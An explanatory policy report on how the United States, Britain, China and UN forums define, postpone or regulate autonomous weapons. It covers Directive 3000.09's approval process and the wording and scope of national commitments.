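# Military Policies on Postponing Autonomous Weapons and Promoting Human-Machine Teaming

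## Autonomous weapons and the human role in using force

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. From about 2012, several armed forces said they would postpone such weapons and invest in human-machine teaming, which divides a military task between people and machines so that each does the part it is expected to do better. The United States has the most detailed public policy, and Britain, France and China have also taken positions. Judging any of these policies requires knowing which weapons it postpones, and that depends less on the technology than on what a person still does before the weapon strikes.

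### What counts as autonomous

The U.S. Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets by itself after someone switches it on. Selecting a target means identifying the individual target, or the specific group of targets, that the weapon will engage, and engaging it means using force against it. The definition comes from Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version and requires human judgment over the use of force and, for some weapons, the approval of senior officials.

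An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator watches it and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage. It still counts as autonomous because it fires unless the operator intervenes.

A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has chosen, time the shot, and steer the munition in its last seconds. "Fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target with no help after launch, also qualify if crews follow procedures that make it as likely as possible that only targets or target groups the operator selected are in front of the seeker when it switches on.

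The word "group" is hard to apply. The Pentagon accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a target group, but not a model of tank. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a case in between. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to find cover by the time the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for single tanks in the area, the directive doesn't make clear whether they are still engaging targets a person selected or have begun to select their own.

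The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that these categories depend on the operator's role, not on how advanced the weapon is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the rules of war, applies the same logic more broadly than the Pentagon, which leaves mines out of its directive. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) counts a landmine as a crude autonomous weapon because the victim sets it off and no operator intervenes.

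The Red Cross also describes how all such weapons work. Sensors measure signs such as heat, shape, speed or a radio signal, and the weapon strikes when the reading fits a "target profile", a general description of a type of target. The user therefore knows what sort of thing the weapon will hit, but not which one, nor exactly when or where. Profiles can be very simple. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) found that fielded weapons often recognised tanks by shape and height and submarines by sound. The only weapons that were designed to detect people were robotic sentry guns, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian.

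Decision-support systems are software that finds, ranks or recommends targets, or drafts plans, but leaves the decision to a person. Israel's military, for example, says its data-processing tools help analysts cross-reference intelligence, while analysts identify the targets, authorised officers approve them and commanders decide whether to strike (Outlook India, 2026). The ICRC treats such tools separately from autonomous weapons, and Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems.

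The separation is clear in policy but leaves a large gap. A gun crew can fire a shell with no electronics at a building that software picked out an hour earlier. No autonomous weapon is involved, yet the software may have done more to determine who died than the software in many guided missiles does. Newer products are even harder to classify. Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI systems would plan and carry out actions in several steps, and Just Security finds no obvious place for it in the Pentagon's scheme.

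### In, on and out of the loop

Public debate mostly uses another vocabulary, which the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch set out in 2012. The "loop" is the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to strike it and striking it. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon uses force only on a human command. With a human *on the loop*, it acts by itself while an operator supervises and can override it. With the human *out of the loop*, it selects and strikes targets without any human input. The Congressional Research Service pairs these labels, in order, with semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised weapons and full autonomy, which is accurate enough for informal discussion.

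Labels such as "out of the loop" do not work as legal categories, and states have never agreed to treat them as such. International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, does not expressly mention autonomous weapons or loops. Its duties fall on people, including, in treaty language, "those who plan or decide upon an attack". A commander who launches a weapon that will search for targets by itself has made such a decision and is responsible for it, even though the usual label places the human out of the loop. Read literally, "without any human input" describes no existing weapon, because someone always chooses to switch the weapon on.

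People also apply the labels to weapons, although the labels describe modes of use. SIPRI found that air-defence systems commonly have both a mode in which the operator must approve every launch and one in which the system fires unless the operator stops it.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee a good decision. In July 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a passenger aircraft. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly registered that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency, but the crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a combat aircraft.

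### One drone in three settings

A small attack drone might carry a camera, a radio link, a warhead and a computer that compares the camera's images with a library of military vehicles.

In semi-autonomous use, a person picks the target. A drone operator, for example, studies the video, marks one armoured vehicle and orders the attack. The drone may then follow that vehicle by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link, but it will not search for a different one. Much of what armies describe as AI-guided attack is of this type. Earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a selected target after losing contact, and their operators flew them by hand until the final dive. In June 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry described a new generation of interceptor drones that work similarly. The operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command, and the interceptor does most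 of the rest.

Now the operator changes a setting that lets the drone select its own targets. It patrols, finds a vehicle that fits the profile and starts its attack while the operator watches the screen, ready to abort. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone is now an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. Whether the supervision is effective depends on how many drones the operator is watching, how many seconds pass between target selection and impact, and whether the communications link holds.

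In the last setting, the operator gives the drone an area, a time limit and a target profile, and it searches and attacks whatever fits the profile with nobody watching. The Israeli Harpy, which hunts for radar transmitters, arguably worked this way as early as the 1990s. In March 2021 a United Nations panel reported on fighting in Libya a year earlier, where forces had used the Turkish Kargu-2 and other munitions. Article 36's *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons* quotes the panel's statement that the weapons could attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". The manufacturer disputes that the Kargu-2 acted autonomously and says a human operator carries out its strikes.

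A weapon's camera, computer and warhead are the same whatever role the human plays, and a military can change that role with a software setting or a standing order. The Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on each target, which Just Security notes would make the drone semi-autonomous in practice. An outsider who took the drone apart could learn what it is able to do, but not whether its owner is keeping a promise to limit how it is used.

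Real cases do not always fit a single setting. On July 6, 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. A *New York Times* investigation, which Outlook India summarises, concluded that people had steered the drone towards the station and that software on board then chose the exact object to hit, probably the propane tanks. If the target was the station, a person selected it and the software only refined the aim, but if the target was the tanks, the software selected it. Russia has not confirmed any of this, and the evidence comes from wreckage and from Ukrainian officials and specialists.

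### Automatic defence is old

Weapons that select targets and fire at them on their own have been in service for decades. Engineers at Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory built the earliest automatic air-defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War. SIPRI found that at least 89 countries owned such systems by 2017.

The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, needs only simple checks to engage a target autonomously. Its radar detects an object, and its computer checks whether the object is approaching, whether its path would hit the ship, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. If the object meets all three criteria, the gun can fire. The process is automated because a missile skimming the sea may leave too few seconds for a person to respond. SIPRI examined 154 systems with some autonomous targeting and found 49 that could engage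 targets without a person's direct involvement, most of them defences against incoming projectiles. In another 50, the software only advised the operator, who decided whether to engage.

Few governments worry much about autonomous guns that shoot at missiles and other plainly military objects, mostly where there are no civilians and nearly always under human supervision. In 2012 the US Department of Defense allowed supervised autonomous weapons to defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden attack, provided that they did not select humans as targets, and required special approval only for weapons that went further. Even the ICRC, which wants a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, would restrict the rest rather than ban them.

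The dispute is over which kinds of autonomy to hold back as the familiar limits on weapons are removed. It concerns weapons that move around instead of staying on a ship's deck, attack instead of defending, target people or ordinary trucks instead of missiles, and operate with nobody watching. The Red Cross sees militaries investing in that direction, and its main examples are loitering munitions (drones that circle until they find a target) and swarms.

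### Three rules of war and one treaty forum

Three rules of the law of armed conflict govern an attack with any weapon. According to the ICRC, each rule appears in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, and in customary law, which also binds states that never joined the treaty.

*Distinction* requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. Wounded and surrendering soldiers may not be attacked, and civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan and decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target, to choose weapons and methods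 that keep civilian harm low, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or the harm would be excessive.

All three rules require judgments about a specific place and moment. A civilian truck that soldiers have commandeered is a lawful target while they use it and normally stops being one when they hand it back. An operator who picks the truck on a screen can judge its status at that moment. The Red Cross reads the rules as requiring an officer who sends a drone to search alone to judge beforehand every strike it might make, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. It acknowledges that opinions differ on when an "attack" with such a weapon begins.

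The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts or bans particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new rule, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* explains.

In the 2010s, militaries said they were cautious about autonomous weapons and favoured human-machine teaming instead, although SIPRI still judged teaming experimental in 2017. But in June 2026 President Trump ordered the US armed forces to adopt AI faster, as Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, and the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. On September 30 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare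 Command. The Pentagon plans to establish it by October 2027, but support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

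## What it means for a military to postpone a weapon

A weapon passes through research, development and testing, production, fielding (issuing it to units), and use. A government that says it is holding back autonomous weapons may be giving up all of these activities, only use, or none, and it may be free to start again whenever it likes. Other states and the public depend on what the government has promised, because a weapon's hardware does not reveal how its owner means to use it.

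### Five kinds of commitment

A *prohibition* is a ban on a weapon with no end date, but prohibitions differ in the stages they cover. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use anti-personnel mines. The CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons forbids only use and transfer, so a member may still develop and stockpile such lasers. Neither treaty mentions research. Members can amend a treaty together, and a single state can leave by giving notice.

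A *moratorium* forbids certain activities until a stated date or event. While it lasts, it can be as strict as a prohibition. A government can revoke its own moratorium early, but the stated end gives critics a specific commitment to hold the government to.

A *requirement of approval* forbids a military to proceed with a weapon without permission. Under Directive 3000.09, for instance, certain autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. Officials can approve one weapon and withhold approval from the next. The requirement slows decisions and identifies who made them, but it does not postpone any weapons if officials always approve them.

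A *statement of no present intention* describes a government's current plan and does not prohibit any stage of work on a weapon. If a minister says that the country has no intention of developing a weapon, scientists can continue researching it without making the statement false. The statement lapses when the plan changes, without anyone having to lift it, and the government might not announce the change.

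*Restraint conditional on rivals* lasts only while other states hold back too. It makes most sense as a limit on fielding and use, because a state that wants to respond quickly to a rival will keep researching and developing the weapon. The state that made the promise judges whether a rival has stopped holding back, often from secret intelligence.

### The moratorium that Heyns proposed

The best-known proposal for a moratorium came from Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions. In *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2013) called on every state to declare a national moratorium on "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of "lethal autonomous robotics", his term for autonomous weapons. The moratorium would last until states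 had agreed on an international framework for the future of these weapons.

The list leaves out research and development, which Heyns had distinguished from testing earlier in the report when he listed the activities that arms-control agreements restrict. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) described a wider pause in "development and deployment" in its press release, *UN human rights expert calls for a moratorium on lethal autonomous robots* (2013). Under the report's wording, engineers could write and improve target-selection software until the first test, which the press release's wording would rule out.

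Heyns thought that such weapons might meet the legal requirements in some circumstances, especially alongside human soldiers, but he put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them. He argued for stopping first because people know little about a weapon's risks before it exists, and once it exists, its availability and the interests behind it may prevent any control. Forecasts make this worse, since a government that expects autonomous weapons to matter will invest in them and so help make the forecast true.

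In 2013, governments able to build autonomous weapons were saying that they did not envisage using them. These statements did not satisfy Heyns. He answered that armies had first used aeroplanes, and later drones, only for surveillance, and had ruled out attacks because of the consequences they foresaw. When a technology offers an advantage over an enemy, he wrote, "initial intentions are often cast aside". Two precedents don't prove a rule, but both involve aircraft, and there are few cases of a military keeping an armed aircraft without arming it further.

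The proposal's weak point is its end condition. Heyns wanted a panel of experts in law, robotics, military operations and ethics to report within a year, with a framework to follow. Thirteen years later, there is no framework. In November 2026 the CCW's members gave themselves two more years to develop an instrument and left its legal form open, according to *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026). A state that had adopted the moratorium in 2013 would still be under it. If states never agree, a moratorium of this type becomes a prohibition, and in a forum that works by consensus, one state that likes the pause can prolong it by refusing to agree.

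States held the talks Heyns had recommended but did not adopt the moratoria. Angela Kane, then the UN's disarmament chief, recalls that the recommendations had no immediate follow-up. She pressed governments to move the subject from the General Assembly's human rights committee to its disarmament committee, where sixteen countries supported taking it to the CCW. Heyns had wanted the moratoria and the talks to run at the same time, so that nobody could take hard-to-reverse steps during the talks. He praised Directive 3000.09 as "a form of moratorium", but other readers of the directive dispute that description.

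### Britain

British ministers have given nearly the same assurance about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, but the meaning of "autonomous" has changed. In a 2011 doctrine note on unmanned aircraft, and again in 2017 doctrine, the Ministry of Defence used the word only for a system that could understand higher-level intent and choose a course of action without depending on human oversight. It called a machine that followed preset rules "automated", however long it flew unattended, so the Israeli Harpy would not count as autonomous.

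Christian Enemark, in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, submitted to a House of Lords inquiry, observed that the strict definition seems to cover only systems controlled by highly sophisticated AI that might emerge in the future. He presumed that the ministry meant such systems when it said that it did not plan to develop lethal autonomous weapons. Airforce Technology reported that an earlier Lords committee had complained in April 2018 and wanted Britain to adopt the same definition as the rest of the world, or a similar one. Johnston (2018), in *UK Government is at risk of "stumbling into dangerous territory"*, quoted the committee's warning about a "semantic haze".

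Ministers then moved from defining the machine to describing the human role. In November 2021 Baroness Goldie, a defence minister, would not tell the Lords that Britain ruled out lethal autonomous weapons. She said that the armed forces "do not use lethal force without context-appropriate human involvement", according to Computer Weekly's *Minister refuses to rule out fully autonomous lethal weapons*. In 2022 the government centred its defence AI policy on this phrase, and in an annex it called weapons unacceptable if they identify, select and attack targets without such involvement. British campaigners first responded in Article 36's *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"*. They welcomed the government's admission that some autonomous weapons are unacceptable but complained that it had given no detail about where the limit lay.

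The 2022 wording improves on the 2017 doctrine because it can apply to weapons that exist, but it can be read very broadly. In one written answer, the Ministry of Defence promised human involvement "across the system lifecycle from development to deployment". Under that wording, the engineer who writes a target profile and the officer who draws a search area on a map both count as involved, even if nobody is watching when the weapon strikes. The same answer denied that Britain possesses "fully autonomous weapon systems" and promised how it would act "when deploying autonomous weapon systems", so only the word "fully" separates what Britain renounces from what it expects to deploy.

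James Cartlidge, another defence minister, repeated in June 2023 that Britain had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. In the same reply he declined to rule out AI in weapons, according to News' *UK minister* (2023). That December a Lords committee on AI in weapon systems published *Proceed with Caution*. The committee wanted meaningful human control at every stage of a weapon's life and an operational definition of autonomous weapons that did not depend on any particular technology. It also wanted Parliament to have a larger role in decisions about these weapons, according to UK Parliament's *Government warned to proceed with caution in development and use of AI*.

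The government replied in 2024 that the committee's message already matched the ministry's approach. Computer Weekly's *Government insists it is acting 'responsibly' on military AI* quotes it as saying that its priority was to maximise military capability against adversaries who "are unlikely to be as responsible". The government claimed to be committed to meaningful human control and to be researching how best to achieve it, but it was reluctant to adopt a working definition. Lord Lisvane, who had chaired the committee, opened a debate on the report in April 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Computer Weekly reported that peers were divided between those who wanted more caution and those who wanted less restraint in order to get ahead of adversaries. One witness from outside government, in evidence published by the UK Parliament, called Britain an outlier on definitions but thought the government's phrase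 "context-appropriate human involvement" might catch on internationally if its meaning were worked out.

Nobody in government has yet done so in public, although the assurance has become firmer. In June 2025 Luke Pollard, then armed forces minister, told MPs that Britain would build networks of crewed, uncrewed and autonomous systems and would always comply with the law of armed conflict, according to UK Parliament's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. In *Defence*, a written answer from February, Pollard (2026) added that the ministry could not delegate responsibility for decisions on the use of force to machines. In *Armed Forces*, an answer from April 23, Pollard (2026) went beyond stating intentions and ruled out "the development or use of autonomous capabilities" that operate without context-appropriate human involvement. This prohibition covers both development and use, but it rests on a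 minister's word, and a later minister can withdraw it in the same way.

Five weeks later Al Carns, the armed forces minister, seemed to make it conditional. He told the *Financial Times* at a drone industry forum in Riga that there should always be a human in the process, but that Britain must be able to remove that person if necessary because its adversaries would not care about keeping one there. He added that some British missiles already find, identify and hit their own targets. According to Swissinfo's *Reino Unido estudia usar armas autónomas que pueden disparar sin intervención humana*, it was unclear whether this was a change of policy. The remarks fit Pollard's answer only if "context-appropriate" can sometimes mean that no person is involved in the final decision. By November Carns had left office and was warning that Britain had fallen behind in making drones, according to PoliticsHome's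 *The UK Is Lagging Behind 'Everyone' In Drone Production, Warns Al Carns* (2026).

British spending and regulation are moving in the direction Carns is pushing. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) puts planned British spending on autonomous systems at more than $6.6 billion by 2030. In August 2026, Britain became the first foreign partner to get access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, whose battlefield data it can use to train military AI. In its *Review of MOD legislation governing autonomous systems* (2026), the Ministry of Defence asked industry and experts how to make regulation "as permissive and simple as possible", though the review dealt with the rules for uncrewed and autonomous systems in general and did not cover the weapons policy.

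Britain used to hold that existing law was enough to govern autonomous weapons. In Geneva, it has now joined the consensus on preparing a new instrument, which might or might not be binding, according to UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development*.

### China

China has called for a ban since early in the talks, but at first only on use. In December 2016 it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons, modelled on the one for blinding lasers. Its position paper of April 2018 dropped that proposal, as Lawfare noted, and recommended only considering how general legal norms applied. A few days later, on April 13, its delegation called for a ban but stressed that it meant use only. The Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms the same day, according to CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach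 to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018).

The coincidence involved no contradiction, because a ban on use leaves a military free to run such contests. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Country Views on Killer Robots* (2018) counted China among 26 countries in favour of a ban, with an asterisk explaining that it supported a ban only on use. Human Rights Watch was not surprised that China exempted development and production, since the country was among the most advanced in pursuing the weapons.

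The 2018 paper also contained a definition with five features, which *China's position on autonomous weapons* quotes. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) kept them almost unchanged:

- lethality, meaning that the weapon carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill;
- autonomy, meaning that no human intervenes or has control during the entire task;
- impossibility of termination, meaning that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started;
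- indiscriminate killing, meaning that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- evolution, meaning that it learns from its surroundings by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China used these five features in 2018 to define lethal autonomous weapons, but in 2022 it used them to define only the "unacceptable" ones. China's 2022 paper proposed that states prohibit weapons with all five features. It did not specify which stages the ban would cover, though its model was the blinding-laser protocol, which covers only use and transfer. The paper called other autonomous weapons "acceptable" if they always stay under human control, can be suspended by people at any time, and comply with the law of armed conflict. Each country would decide how to regulate these.

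Chinese officials have sometimes used broader language. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2021 Li Song, the country's disarmament ambassador, urged the great powers to show restraint in developing AI weapons. The 2022 paper called for more self-restraint in research and development but did not name anything that a laboratory should stop doing. In May 2026 Meng Xiangqing, the head of China's delegation to the Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, opposed the "development and use" of lethal intelligent weapons that lack human control, according to *China opposes devt and use of lethal intelligent weapons* in the state newspaper Global Times. Those words would close the gap between use and development if China wrote them into a treaty proposal, but so far they are only an answer given at a conference.

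China's formal position has hardly changed. Its *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW in November, asks for balance between military needs and humanitarian concerns but offers no new definition. Also that month, China abstained when 156 states voted in a General Assembly committee for urgent work on a binding instrument. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026) finds that the five-feature threshold stood unchanged through the 2025 talks. China says it will support a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", meaning after states agree on definitions and scope. Since the CCW works by consensus, China can itself decide whether that has happened.

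### The weapon that nobody wants

A state that defines the forbidden weapon as something nobody can build gains a reputation for restraint while keeping every weapon it planned to buy. China's proposal is the most open to this objection because a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban. Adding an off switch or freezing the software before launch would exempt it. Only an unlawful weapon could have the fourth feature, since the law of armed conflict already forbids attacks that make no distinction between targets. Mako argues that the threshold excludes a wide range of new weapons, many of which China is developing, and that some of them could still fail to tell civilians from soldiers. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6*, Canada raised a different problem in 2022, which was that the emphasis on lethality might allow weapons meant to injure.

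China replies that autonomy in one part of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, so a general ban might deprive countries of legitimate defences and of peaceful uses of the same technology. It also says its list is open to additions and has invited more precise criteria for autonomy and evolution. British ministers, by contrast, say no definition of the machine is necessary. Goldie told the Lords that robustly applying existing humanitarian law was the best way to keep any weapon lawful and ethical, whatever its level of autonomy.

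The reply is partly right. Wide definitions also cause problems. Heyns counted a supervised weapon as autonomous if it acts too fast for its supervisor to override it, which might well include the Phalanx gun. He tried to exclude "automatic" machines that work in structured and predictable surroundings, but navies could dispute whether the sea fits that description. A ban is also not flawed just because nobody has fielded the weapon. States banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely, and they still gave something up because several armies had been working on them.

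The better test of whether a military is postponing a weapon is whether anyone would want the weapon if it were allowed. Blinding lasers pass this test because armies wanted them. China's proposed prohibition gives up almost nothing. It covers a weapon that nobody can stop, that kills whatever it meets and that behaves in ways its makers did not expect, and it is hard to think of a commander who would want one. The British doctrine of 2011 and 2017 does slightly better, since a general might want a machine that could understand orders, but no such machine was available. France's defence ethics committee drew a comparable line in 2021 between fully and partially autonomous weapons. Britain's present policy could exclude weapons that armies want today, but nobody outside the Ministry of Defence can tell which ones.

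### A drone that searches alone

Engineers can build a small attack drone that, once an officer launches it, hunts for military trucks without human supervision, and armies want this weapon.

Heyns's moratorium plainly covers the drone. A state could continue the research behind it but could not test, buy, deploy or use it. Under Directive 3000.09, the drone can go ahead if senior officials approve it. Under the British doctrine of 2017, it counted as automated rather than autonomous, so Britain's promise not to develop autonomous weapons did not apply.

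Pollard's 2026 answer might apply, in which case the ministry would have to say whether an officer who sets the area, time and profile has been involved enough. It could reasonably say yes for a desert where only enemy vehicles move and no for a road that farmers use. It is sensible for the standard to vary with context, since the legal duties vary too. But the ministry has published no examples, so a critic who saw the drone in service could not show that Britain had broken its word.

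The drone is neither banned nor "acceptable" under China's 2022 paper, which has no rule for weapons between those two categories. The drone is lethal and flies without human control. If it has no radio link, nobody can stop it either, unless the time limit counts as a way of ending its mission. But it does not attack regardless of target or learn as it flies, so it lacks two of the five features a weapon must have to be banned. It is not "acceptable" either, because people cannot suspend it at any time. It could become acceptable with a working radio link and an abort button.

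| Commitment | Kind | Stages forbidden | The drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heyns's proposal (2013) | Moratorium | Testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use | Forbidden until states agree on a framework |
| United States, Directive 3000.09 | Requirement of approval | Development and fielding without senior approval | Allowed once officials approve |
| Britain (2026) | Prohibition by ministerial statement, which Carns's remarks made look conditional | Development and use without "context-appropriate human involvement" | Unclear |
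| China (2022 proposal) | Prohibition of weapons with all five features, if states agree to a treaty | Not specified; the blinding-laser protocol, its model, covers use and transfer | Not forbidden |

The stage a pledge covers also determines how quickly a state can abandon it. A military that has renounced only the use of the drone may have thousands in storage and crews trained with them, and it can change its policy in an afternoon. One that has also given up testing and production would need at least months to field the drone, and its rivals might notice.

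## The United States directive: human judgment and senior approval

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons but does not ban any type. How much it restricts these weapons therefore depends on which ones reach those officials, what the officials have to check, and whether they ever refuse. The 2023 text, the latest published, sets out the approval procedure in detail but does not define its central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Pentagon has published almost nothing about the procedure's results.

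### What the directive covers

The Department of Defense applies the directive to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons at every stage from design to use. It covers weapons that jam or disable as well as weapons that kill. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system. It also excludes the CIA's armed drones, because it binds only organisations inside the department.

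Every weapon the directive covers must meet some common requirements, whether or not senior officials review it. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended, and if it can't, it must break off or get an operator's input before continuing. Lawyers must review it. Its controls must make clear to a trained operator which actions the person performs and which the machine performs.

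The department defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still accomplishing the mission, so a weapon does not have to be as safe as engineers could make it. The department adds that minimising failures does not mean removing the risk by never attacking. That is reasonable, since every weapon sometimes goes wrong. But the directive gives no figure for acceptable levels, so somebody has to decide what is acceptable for each weapon.

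### Which weapons skip senior review

Four kinds of weapon do not need approval from senior officials:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are meant to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend occupied bases, or crewed ships, vehicles and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target materiel (equipment) and not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against materiel;
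- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as a jammer.

All other autonomous weapons need the review, including ordinary weapons modified to act autonomously. An approved weapon also needs it if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the old approval no longer covers it.

The armed service that wants the weapon makes the first classification. Pentagon purchasing rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt from review, before formal development and again before fielding. A cross-department working group will advise on whether a weapon needs the review, but only when a service asks. The directive does not require anyone outside the service to confirm the classification. A programme manager in a hurry has good reason to prefer the label "semi-autonomous", which is easier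 to justify because the definition depends on what the weapon "is intended" to engage, not on what it could engage.

### Two approvals and a waiver

Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons, replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

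Formal development starts fairly late, so laboratories can do years of research and build early prototypes before they need permission. In major programmes it begins at "Milestone B", when the Pentagon commits to engineering a product, and in smaller ones after a preliminary design review. A prototype counts as fielded if a unit takes it to war, but not if it is used only in tests, exercises or experiments. Under the directive, both reviews apply when the department plans to develop a weapon and then field it, which suggests that a drone developed with a company's own money would face only the later review.

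| Subject | What officials verify before formal development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, doctrine and training allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon stays within the commander's limits, breaks off or asks an operator | No separate item |
| People and things that are not targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for the risks to them | No separate item |
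| Failure and tampering | The design makes both less likely and less harmful | Protections are in place, and someone is monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Adequate plans exist | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can correct the software quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, the controls are understandable, and operators can switch functions off |
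| AI principles | Plans exist for following the department's principles | Deployment and use follow them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The directive explicitly lists risks to bystanders only at the design stage. Before fielding, officials consider these risks indirectly, through the legal review and tests whose rigour must match the harm an unintended attack could do.

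In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking civilian, to waive the senior review. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. Even with a waiver, the department must still test the weapon and have lawyers review it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes a check that Congress added in the defence act for fiscal 2026. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of a waiver, in an unclassified document that identifies the weapon, the reason and the expected duration. *The NDAA* points out that the Pentagon need not tell the committees if the waiver runs longer than expected.

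### A ship's gun and a swarm

Suppose the Navy wants a new radar-guided gun for a crewed destroyer. The gun would shoot down incoming missiles by itself while a sailor watched a console and could stop it. Although the gun is autonomous, it is exempt from senior approval because a person supervises it, it fires at equipment, and it protects a crewed ship from attacks that leave no time to deliberate. The Navy records that conclusion, tests the gun, gets the legal review and trains the crews without having to involve the under secretaries.

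The same gun is still exempt from senior review if the Navy puts it on an uncrewed vessel to defend that vessel. Letting it fire with nobody at the console requires senior review, and the combatant commander (the officer in charge of operations in a region such as the Pacific) may not use it that way without approval. Fast attack boats are a harder case because the exemption depends on whether the target is materiel, and a boat is equipment even with people aboard. A gun that sinks boats therefore seems to qualify if the attack is sudden enough, but a gun that aims at the people aboard would not.

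Suppose the Army proposes 200 small drones that search a valley for enemy infantry and kill them without human supervision. No exemption applies, because the drones select their own targets and the targets are people. Adding a supervisor would not exempt them, since the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only materiel targets.

In its request to the under secretary for policy, the Army has to explain how anyone exercises judgment over a swarm that nobody watches. It would probably answer that an officer studies the valley, draws a boundary, sets a two-hour limit and decides that any group of people carrying rifles there is hostile. It also has to explain what a drone does when it reaches the boundary or the time runs out. The hardest part would be addressing the risk to people who are not targets, such as a farmer with a hunting rifle, a soldier with his hands up or a wounded soldier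 on the ground. The Army would have to show that the valley contained no civilians or that its drones, unlike the sentry guns SIPRI examined, could recognise them. Even with no civilians there, it would still have to address the risk to soldiers trying to surrender.

The officials could refuse or ask for something narrower, but nothing in the directive tells them to refuse because the targets are people. If the answers satisfy all three officials, the Army may develop the swarm. It must return for a second approval before fielding the swarm, and by then it needs test results, trained operators and a complete legal review. If the Army later wants to use the swarm in a town, it will probably need both approvals again because the surroundings have changed. If a war begins before the approvals are complete, the deputy secretary can waive them.

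The Army could also avoid the review by building the swarm so that an operator picks out one platoon on a video feed and orders the drones to attack only that platoon. The swarm would then count as semi-autonomous and be exempt. That label becomes doubtful once the platoon disperses and the drones have to work out who belonged to it, as with the scattered tanks in Just Security's example.

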